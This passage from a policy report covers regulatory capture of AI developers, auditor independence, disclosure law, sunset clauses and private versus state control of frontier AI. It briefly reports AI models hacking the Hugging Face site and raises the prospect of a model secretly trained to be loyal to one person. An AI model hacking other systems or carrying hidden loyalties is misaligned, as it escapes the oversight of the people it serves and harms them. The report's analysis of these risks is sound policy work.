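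Companies have since spent much more on influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That is about five hours of Anthropic's revenue at its early-2026 rate. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Election spending was far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. But POGO notes that some of these companies favor more oversight.

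Staff also move between government and the AI industry. By August 2026, Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had found 98 senior officials from the Biden administration in the industry. OpenAI had hired 22 former Biden officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior AI adviser to the Trump administration, Common Dreams reports. Revolving Door Project campaigns against such moves, and its counts do not show that anyone changed a decision to get a job. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected such moves to become as common as in the defense industry once AI rules had large financial consequences. A speaker at a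 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing cited a government audit that found 1,700 former senior defense officials at 14 large contractors.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for known patterns of corporate influence. It found 27, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but they rarely show whether those efforts caused a particular decision.

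### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows the link between influence and decisions more clearly, because investigators examined the records after two fatal crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. This lets the FAA use many more engineers than it could hire, but an engineer who finds a problem may have to tell an employer to delay its own product. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

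Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted to update its 737 quickly, without requiring expensive new training for pilots. The new model's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. One faulty sensor could activate the software. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

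*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Transportation Committee report by Democratic staff, blamed "regulatory capture" after an 18-month investigation. It found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety because it wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. Boeing also withheld a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction. Federal guidelines assume four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) adds that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

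A less critical report from the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The withheld test is weak evidence of capture, because it suggests that Boeing deceived the FAA. The overruled experts are better evidence, because their managers had good advice and still sided with Boeing. The inspector general's finding doesn't settle the question either, because industry can influence the process itself. Boeing lobbied for wider delegation, and Congress expanded it in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. This was probably weak capture on Carpenter and Moss's scale, since passengers were still much safer with the FAA than without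 it.

The pressure continued even after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the plane could fly again.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf, and created penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI law should go further and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, have the regulator choose each developer's verifier and collect the fees. The regulator's own staff should also assess any new kind of ability, because a private verifier has no established method to follow.

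### When officials bend the company

Officials can also use their power over a company for private or partisan ends. White House tapes from the early 1970s record President Nixon discussing how the threat of antitrust suits might improve the television networks' coverage of him, and he thought the threat was more useful than the suits. An official could similarly use a contract, a data center permit or the votes attached to government shares to pressure an AI developer and influence what its model tells hundreds of millions of people.

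The government's treatment of Anthropic after their contract dispute has shown how far officials may go to punish a supplier. Officials could also apply pressure that is harder to spot. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That is a reasonable goal for a government buyer, but an official could call any unwelcome answer biased and threaten to cancel the contract.

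Carpenter and Moss's test works here with the roles reversed. An investigator would look for a shift away from the law's purpose and evidence that an official caused it for personal or political gain. One sign is that a friendly company goes unpunished for the same conduct. Another is a demand unrelated to the legal power used to make it, such as asking a company to change a model's political answers during a review of its hacking skills. The law should ban such demands and let companies report them to a court or an inspector general. More discretion may help a regulator resist industry, but it also increases this danger.

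### Which remedies work

Separating promotion from regulation protects safety officials from superiors who want the industry to grow, but it is not enough to prevent capture. Congress separated the two for nuclear power in 1974 by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, but the new regulator still let the Davis-Besse plant delay an inspection to save its owner money. Congress also removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, yet the agency approved the flawed 737 MAX two decades later. CAISI would still be better off outside the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology and owns shares in Intel. However, a small agency without a cabinet secretary to defend it may lose its budget.

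In-house expertise reduces a company's control of information, as AISI's record of finding flaws suggests. Hiring 50 specialists at $600,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which is three times CAISI's budget but less than a day of Anthropic's early-2026 revenue. Congress should pay for these specialists itself. Technology companies have funded technical advisers in congressional offices, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that added technical expertise sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That may improve a bill, but lawmakers should not have to wonder whose interests their advisers serve.

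Cooling-off periods aim to stop officials from trading decisions for jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. Current federal law mostly bars former officials from lobbying their old agency for a time, but generally lets them work for companies it regulates. Scott Gottlieb, for example, joined Pfizer's board 83 days after he left the Food and Drug Administration.

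Defenders of officials' moves into industry argue that former regulators help companies comply, and that officials who want a good job later may enforce the rules strictly to show their skill. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) examined the careers of 6,430 directors and executives at large American companies and found that the pattern varied by agency, rank and industry. It recommends different limits for different agencies and destinations. AI testers may evaluate every leading developer, so a ban on joining companies they have tested would exclude them from most of the best jobs in their field. A one-year ban with full salary paid throughout would be fairer, but it would cost $600,000 per departure.

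Rival evaluators make it harder for an agency friendly to the developer to hide a problem. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. But foreign regulators had earlier relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so several evaluators help only if they do their own tests. For AI, CAISI, AISI and at least one private laboratory should each have direct access to the model. The developer has to support several sets of tests, and each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, so the testers should work on the developer's servers where possible.

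Funded public advocates can argue for people who each lose too little, say 30 cents, to argue for themselves. Many US states pay consumer advocates to oppose utilities in rate cases. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that regulators still allow utilities generous returns, so these advocates don't always win. A public advocate on AI would need access to confidential test results and the right to appeal a license. Involving the advocate would slow some decisions, so emergency orders should take effect before the advocate responds.

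Publishing officials' contacts with companies makes lobbying easier to trace. The European Commission registers its senior members' meetings, which allowed one expert in the interview study to report that 77 percent of those on AI in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough to limit industry's influence, and companies can move sensitive conversations to dinners or private calls. But publishing contacts costs little and lets investigators compare their dates with changes in policy.

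These remedies all have greater drawbacks when most of the experts work in industry. A regulator that refused to hire from AI companies or talk to their engineers would misunderstand the models it was supposed to control. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) argues for close ties between agencies and industry. Officials can keep much of that benefit by hiring industry specialists, barring them from decisions about their former employers, and checking a developer's most important claims with tests the developer did not design.

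## Audits, disclosure and expiry dates

Even officials who are independent of industry can make bad decisions about AI, so outsiders need a way to discover those decisions and respond. For each power in a hybrid arrangement, drafters should specify who is accountable for its use, to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

### How each partner can blame the other

Suppose a model passes a voluntary government test, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital network. The developer can say that official testers examined the model, and the agency can say that it had no power to stop the release. Both are right, so nobody answers for the harm. To prevent this, the law or contract should name one person to make each decision, however many others advise.

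Secrecy makes it easier to avoid blame. The developer may tell a reporter who asks for test results that they are classified, while the agency may refuse to release them because they contain the developer's trade secrets. Both reasons can be valid, but together they can hide an entire decision from the public. The US government has not published its model review framework and has no official list of its shareholdings.

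### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit can overcome some of this secrecy, because an auditor can read confidential records and report a conclusion. But if the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can dismiss it, the auditor may lose its next contract after a harsh report.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring and paying their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors skipped some measurements.

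The researchers assigned each of the other 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the control group, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. The improvement held even among auditors who worked in both groups at once, so the change in incentives explains it better than a difference in the auditors' honesty. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

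Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator could already strip dishonest auditors of their certificates, and no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did not stop the false reports. This is a bad sign for the FRONTIER Act, which relies on a similar threat to keep verifiers strict.

The researchers tested all the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat visits or the higher fee. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

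AI audits are harder to check than pollution readings, which should be similar no matter which engineer samples the chimney. Two teams that test the same model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one is better at drawing them out. If accuracy is judged by whether the teams agree, an accuracy bonus could reward both for using the same familiar tests. It would be safer to pay auditors a flat fee and have a second team repeat some of the tests and look for anything the first team missed.

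There are also few qualified AI auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field hold shares in frontier developers. It recommends a public register of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. A random draw would work only among auditors who meet these rules, so at first a public body might have only three or four auditors to choose from.

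### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audits into three levels. A model-level audit tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as those that protect its weights or record its use. A governance-level audit examines who can approve a release or overrule a safety team.

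Model tests give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a developer audited once a year could release three models between audits. A sensible schedule would require a governance audit once a year and new model tests before each major release.

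The access an auditor needs depends on the level. Policies and organization charts show how a developer is supposed to make release decisions. An auditor needs internal messages and private interviews with staff to learn how a decision was actually made, and logs and code to check a test result. As with outside testing, the most sensitive material should stay on the developer's premises.

The audit report should go to the developer's board and the regulator at the same time. If managers see it first, they can press for softer wording. An internal audit team that reports to the board can work faster and see more than outsiders can, but the company still pays its salaries, so the regulator should be able to read its work too.

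### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," depends heavily on auditors. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Each company made four commitments:

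1. to run internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking other systems
2. to have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. to have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports

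The third commitment has a large gap. Under the text reproduced in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. The company also appears free to choose, pay and dismiss its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat's control group were.

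The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish it. Directors can be a serious check, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who displeased him. The accord sets no penalty for breaking a commitment. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does say that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

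A company that lied about its audits could still be sued, by the Federal Trade Commission if it deceived consumers or by investors if its false statements affected the share price. But Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Trump also has political ties to OpenAI, one of the signatories. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

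The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, follows up on the accord. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks.

One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the leaders' warning that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Early reports would be valuable, but a company in a dispute with Michael's department might hesitate to send him evidence of its mistakes, because he also wrote the memo that helped justify the Pentagon's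 blacklisting of Anthropic. A technical body with no power over contracts should receive the reports instead.

On December 3 the task force agreed on dates with the six companies, although the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement, and Stan sets out its five commitments:

| Date | What each company has promised |
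|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement, because reporters can now check whether a company has hired an auditor. But a board committee could meet on January 31 without any audit findings. The task force's 120 days end around February 12, so it may have to judge self-regulation before any auditor has finished. The task force could fix this by asking for a first audit report by a fixed date and publishing each auditor's name, along with who chose the auditor and who can dismiss it.

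### What disclosure law reaches

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies, but not from private companies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that research data held by a federally funded group were not agency records, even though the agency had the right to obtain them. If government inspectors read an AI developer's logs on the developer's computers and take no copies, the public may therefore have no right to request those logs.

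The Freedom of Information Act partly covers contractors, because a 2007 amendment extended it to records that a contractor keeps for an agency for records management. The contract for a public AI laboratory should list the records that belong to the government, including test results and incident reports.

Even when an agency has a record, it may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. Many courts used to require proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Promising a developer secrecy for everything therefore makes later requests much easier to refuse. The testing agreement should instead list what the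 agency will publish.

For each reviewed model, an agency could safely publish:

- the version it tested, the dates, and the kinds of danger it looked for
- any access that testers requested and did not get
- whether the model crossed a threshold, and how many serious problems remained at release
- who made the final decision, and under which legal power

None of this reveals a test question or an unfixed flaw. The agency could also publish a hash of each secret test, a short code computed from the test file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. When the agency retires the test and releases the questions, outsiders could use the hash to check that officials had not changed them to favor a company.

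### Inspectors who can read the secrets

Some decisions will stay secret, so the public needs investigators with clearance. An inspector general works inside a department, can read classified files, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. But the secretary of defense can stop an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds, though he or she must notify Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate those who had sued.

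The Government Accountability Office is better protected, because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him or her. It can examine many contractors' records that relate directly to a federal contract, but it has no general right to inspect a developer that sells nothing to the government. A licensing law should grant that access. The office's investigations often take many months, so they are better suited to reviewing how officials have used a power than to settling a dispute over next week's release.

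Both bodies depend on someone telling them where to look. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised cybersecurity concerns months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that those concerns went unheeded. An outside auditor would have had trouble finding such warnings without help from staff.

Federal law protects defense contractors' employees who report serious wrongdoing or a substantial danger to public health or safety related to a contract, but it may not protect someone who works only on a commercial model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives special protection to staff who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to find a problem in another team's work might not be covered.

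Companies can also use money to keep staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. If an employer fires someone with a $600,000 salary and $5 million in unvested shares, double back pay for a year would be $1.2 million, less than a quarter of the value of the lost shares. The law should restore the shares too, and void any agreement that forbids a report to the regulator.

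Whistleblower protection should cover employees who report a concern to a cleared official, an inspector general or a congressional committee, even if the concern proves wrong. It need not cover employees who publish a safeguard's weaknesses online, because those details could help criminals.

### When renewal becomes routine

Audits and disclosures are more useful when they come before a decision that someone has to make. A sunset clause can force such a decision by ending a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Drafters can choose among three forms of the clause.

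| Form | How it works | Best use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The power ends, with no built-in way to extend it | A single emergency order | The danger may outlast the order |
| Renewal vote | The power ends unless legislators extend it | A continuing power over companies | Legislators may renew it without looking |
| Expiry tied to a review | Legislators may extend the power only after an independent review | A secret or technical power | A late review can end a useful power |

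Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times since 1950. Presidents of both parties use it and military suppliers depend on it, so a lapse causes trouble at once, while the gains from a careful review are uncertain. In 2018 Congress extended the act to 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, which few members wanted to defeat over an unrelated clause. The act's expiry dates still have some effect, as the 2025 lapse showed, but they rarely lead Congress to reconsider whether presidents should have these powers.

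Surveillance law shows that disclosure can make an expiry date matter. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the government demand business records, and officials secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress renewed it in 2011 while that program was still classified. After Edward Snowden revealed the program in June 2013, a House amendment to cut off its funding failed by 217 votes to 205. But section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law ending the bulk collection.

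The law did not change at the deadline in 2011 or after the leak in 2013. The leak combined with a deadline gave reformers an advantage, because the power would end if Congress did nothing. Tying expiry to a published review can give legislators the information they need without waiting for a leak.

Texas has used this approach since 1977. Most state agencies have an abolition date, usually every 12 years, and a commission reviews each agency before the legislature votes. The system has abolished dozens of agencies, though it keeps most of them. But in 2019 the legislature failed to agree on a bill to continue the state plumbing board, and the governor had to use his hurricane-disaster powers to keep it running. A short wind-down period would have been better. Congress could also waive a required review by passing another law, but it would have to do so openly.

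Expiry dates should apply mainly to the state's coercive powers. If a developer's duty to report accidents also expired, the industry could escape it just by blocking a renewal bill. That duty should continue until Congress repeals it.

### Clauses for a testing program

Suppose Congress let a public testing body examine every model above a stated threshold and delay a dangerous one for up to 14 days. The accountability clauses could read as follows:

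1. **Decision.** The director of the testing body decides on any delay, signs the order and gives written reasons. Advice from another agency does not transfer this responsibility.
2. **Appointment.** A separate oversight board draws each developer's auditor at random from an approved list, for two years. Only the board may dismiss the auditor.
3. **Payment.** Developers pay a levy into a common fund, which pays auditors a flat fee that covers the full cost of the work.
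4. **Access.** Auditors may read logs, incident records and safety messages, and interview staff alone. They may not remove model weights from the developer's premises.
5. **Rechecks.** A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests. The first auditor does not learn in advance which ones.
6. **Reports.** The auditor sends its full report on the same day to the developer's board, the testing body, the Government Accountability Office and cleared congressional staff. The testing body publishes a summary within 30 days.
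7. **Whistleblowers.** No developer or agency may punish anyone who reports a danger in good faith to an official named in this law. A court may restore the person's job, pay and shares.
8. **Consequences.** A developer that misleads an auditor pays up to 1 percent of its yearly revenue and may not release the model until a new audit is complete. An order without written reasons has no effect, and the state compensates the developer for an unlawful delay.
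9. **Expiry.** The power to delay models ends after three years. Congress may renew it only after the Government Accountability Office has published a review of every delay, at least 90 days before the vote. If the review is late, the power continues for one final period of 90 days. The duties to report incidents and undergo audits do not expire.

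## Choosing between private, hybrid and state control

Even a hybrid arrangement with good audits and expiry dates might be worse than leaving developers alone or replacing them with a state project. People who compare the three often disagree because they fear different things. Someone who worries most about spies will want guards and secrecy, while someone who worries most about dictatorship will want many independent developers. Six criteria cover most of these concerns:

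- Catastrophic risk: how likely is an accident or attack that kills many people?
- Concentration of power: could a few executives or officials use the models to escape everyone else's control?
- Security: can spies or criminals steal the weights?
- Speed: how soon do useful models, and defenses against dangerous ones, reach the people who need them?
- Fair sharing of gains: who gets the money and the access?
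- Reversibility: can the country change course if the arrangement works badly?

Adding up scores on the six criteria would be misleading, because faster progress can't make up for a permanent dictatorship. Reversibility should count for more while nobody knows which danger is greatest. Congress could tighten a license next year, but it would struggle to recreate five competing developers after merging them. Private control isn't fully reversible either, since no law can recall published model weights or undo a disaster.

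### A model of who should run a public service

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private company. Their main example was prisons. No contract can specify everything that makes a prison good, so a manager can often save money in ways that do harm without breaching the contract, such as hiring cheaper guards. A private owner can make these cuts without permission, while a public manager needs the government's approval and so has to take the harm into account. But the public manager also keeps less of any gain, which weakens the incentive to find harmless savings.

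A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a manager spends effort worth e million dollars on cutting costs. This saves 20√e million dollars, so each extra dollar of effort saves less than the one before. The cuts also do harm equal to θ times the saving. If θ is 0.2, each dollar saved does 20 cents of harm.

A private owner ignores the harm and chooses e to maximize 20√e − e. The answer is e = 100, which saves $200 million. After subtracting the effort and the harm, the net value to society is 100 − 200θ.

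A public manager has to bargain with the government over the net gain, (1 − θ) × 20√e. Suppose the government could get half of this gain by hiring a replacement. The two sides split the other half equally, so the manager gets a quarter of the gain and chooses e = 6.25(1 − θ)². The net value to society is then 43.75(1 − θ)².

The table adds a hybrid that Hart and colleagues did not analyze separately, in which fines or liability make a private owner pay for half of the harm. The last column shows the best possible result, which would occur if a manager kept the whole saving and paid for all the harm.

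| Harm per dollar saved (θ) | Private owner | Private owner who pays for half the harm | Public manager | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 63 | 28 | 64 |
| 0.6 | −20 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.8 | −60 | −12 | 1.75 | 4 |

Private ownership does better than public ownership when θ is below about 0.43. The hybrid comes close to the best possible result when θ is low and cuts do little harm, matches public ownership when θ is 0.6, and does worse than public ownership when θ is 0.8. The hybrid would do better if the regulator could detect more of the harm and charge the owner for it.

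Hart and colleagues treat a regulated company as a private owner with an incomplete contract. They also treat a company that runs a government-owned prison for some years as holding the residual control rights during that time, meaning that it decides whatever the contract leaves open. By that reasoning, a government could own every building at an AI laboratory and still get a private owner's cost-cutting if the contractor held those rights.

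The full model also lets managers improve quality. A private owner gets half the value of an improvement by negotiating a higher price, while the public manager in the example would get only a quarter. Hart and colleagues therefore favor private weapons makers, since innovation matters a great deal and the government can test a weapon against its specification. But they favor public armed forces, because a private army could hold the country to ransom. A government can fire a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a private company to break its contract before acting against it. Frontier AI resembles both cases. A buyer can test a coding model as it would a weapon. But a model that could take down a country's networks would give its owner some of the power of a private army.

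The model leaves out much of what matters for AI. Hart and colleagues assume that cost cuts never do more harm than they save, but skipping a $10 million safety test could lead to billions of dollars in damage. Such a risk would favor public ownership if officials noticed the harm and cared about it, as the basic model assumes. When Hart and colleagues relax that assumption, corrupt politicians privatize too much, because a private owner can pay a larger bribe, and politicians who reward supporters with jobs privatize too little. The main model also has only one supplier, so it can't show what happens when developers race each other.

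### Evidence from ambulances, care homes and part-owned companies

Ambulances in Stockholm provide a direct test, because patients are assigned to public or private ones largely by chance. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that private ambulances cost less and did better on what the contracts measured, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4 percent higher risk of dying within three years, which came to 420 more deaths a year in total. The companies seem to have saved money by employing lower-quality staff. IFN, a Swedish research institute, has a follow-up project, *Procure Better*, on whether stricter contracts can solve the problem.

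Competition can change the result. *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) found that death rates fell when Sweden opened elderly care to private providers. Families can compare care homes, but people who need an ambulance don't choose between providers. AI customers can compare how well two models write code. On catastrophic risk, though, AI is closer to the ambulances, because customers can't easily tell which model is more likely to help a terrorist, and the victims may not be customers at all.

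Companies that are partly state-owned have a poor record on efficiency. *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989) found that large industrial companies with mixed or full state ownership performed substantially worse than similar private ones. *Public versus Private Ownership*, a review of the debate, found that most empirical research favors private ownership in competitive markets, although it is hard to know how the same company would have done under a different owner. According to *State ownership and performance* (2014), majority state-owned companies fall behind in severe downturns even in developed economies. Part of the reason may be that governments want them to keep workers employed.

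The evidence from China is mixed. Some research finds that companies improved after partial privatization. But Meyer and Wu, whose work MacroPolo summarizes, warn that the state's best assets may pass to private owners, which would make performance appear to improve when it had not. Milhaupt and Zheng argue in *Why Mixed-Ownership Reforms Cannot Fix China's State Sector* (2017) that changing who owns the shares achieves little while the state keeps intervening in companies of every kind.

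These findings are a reason for caution about large government shareholdings. They are much less relevant to licensing or testing, which do not change who owns the developer. Most also concern profit and efficiency, and a developer that spent more than its rivals on safety could look worse on both.

### The case for private control

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in AI would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support. His argument is convincing for ordinary products, but competition also rewards a developer for shortening its safety tests, which customers can't easily detect.

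Thierer also considers government control a danger to speech and freedom. Private ownership keeps models out of officials' direct control but leaves great power with unelected executives. Thierer would address AI's harms with broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Rules strong enough to stop a dangerous release would also create a hybrid, so his dispute with supporters of hybrids is partly about how much discretion officials should have.

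The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to keep private ownership but spread it around the world. Under the model he describes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), people and governments everywhere could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would still set safety rules and could block a product, but would promise not to nationalize the company. Bostrom says today's industry already roughly fits this description.

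The first of Bostrom's three main premises is that property law is older and better tested than any new institution for AI. That is true, but the Fable 5 shutdown showed that a government can take control of a product without changing who owns the company's shares. Bostrom proposes making seizure difficult, for example by putting data centers abroad or giving foreign countries digital keys that would let a large enough group of them shut down American data centers. Those protections could also obstruct a government that had a good reason to step in, and the keys would be an obvious target for hackers.

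Bostrom also expects foreign investors to have less reason to race against a company they partly own. He concedes that this would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, though it might make those projects less urgent.

Bostrom's third premise is that open investment would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and at 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the coefficient doesn't measure control. Purely as an illustration, Bostrom suggests share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders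 would cast 91 percent of the votes.

### The case for a state project

In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that no start-up can handle superintelligence. He imagines the leading developers merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, which would work with them much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but he does not insist on literal nationalization. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) carefully examines whether such a merger would help.

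Aschenbrenner's most concrete premise is that private companies can't protect their model weights from a determined foreign state. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory already. If that is right, safety work at American companies can't stop a less careful government from running a stolen copy. Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier attacks. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

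He also argues that a democratic government should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. American courts, laws and military traditions have restrained the state for centuries, whereas a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow it. But those restraints work partly because power is divided, and a merger would reduce the division in three ways:

- There would be fewer outside experts able to discover abuse, such as a model secretly trained to be loyal to one person.
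- The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- The project would work more closely with the president, who could give it more attention than five separate companies.

Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Forethought doubts that such checks would hold once the project had enormous power. A company in a competitive market has to offer good access to survive, while a monopoly could abandon a promise of access whenever its leaders changed their minds.

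Safety is another reason to merge, since a single project could use its lead to test models instead of racing American rivals. Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce racing within the West, though regulation could also do so. China might respond with a merger of its own. The government could also find it politically difficult to pause a project it had created to beat China.

Aschenbrenner's best argument is that ordinary rulemaking would be far too slow if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, because officials may have to make dangerous decisions every week. Bostrom agrees that no legislature could manage such a period through regulations. But he would place officials inside the company or assign the company a permanent government task force, which could speed up decisions without a merger.

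Aschenbrenner regards some form of state project as inevitable and forecast that it would begin between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, the leading developers are still separate private companies, so the forecast hasn't come true yet but still could. Forethought considers a single project plausible but not inevitable. Suppose a leading model costs $10 billion to develop and customers will pay $25 billion for its services. Two developers that split the revenue would each receive $12.5 billion and cover their costs, so high costs alone don't force everyone into one project.

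Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. Forethought would look more favorably on a merger if the government could secure only one project, if regulation failed to slow a domestic race, or if someone designed checks that a very powerful project couldn't ignore.

### The case for a hybrid

One argument for hybrid control is that companies already have the researchers and the money. A government that works with them can start at once, while a new state laboratory might take years to catch up. The drawback is that officials who need a company's engineers may hesitate to punish it.

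A government can also get the powers that matter most for safety, such as testing models and delaying their release, without taking ownership. This approach works for dangers that lawmakers can describe in advance, but unforeseen dangers require an emergency power, which officials can abuse.

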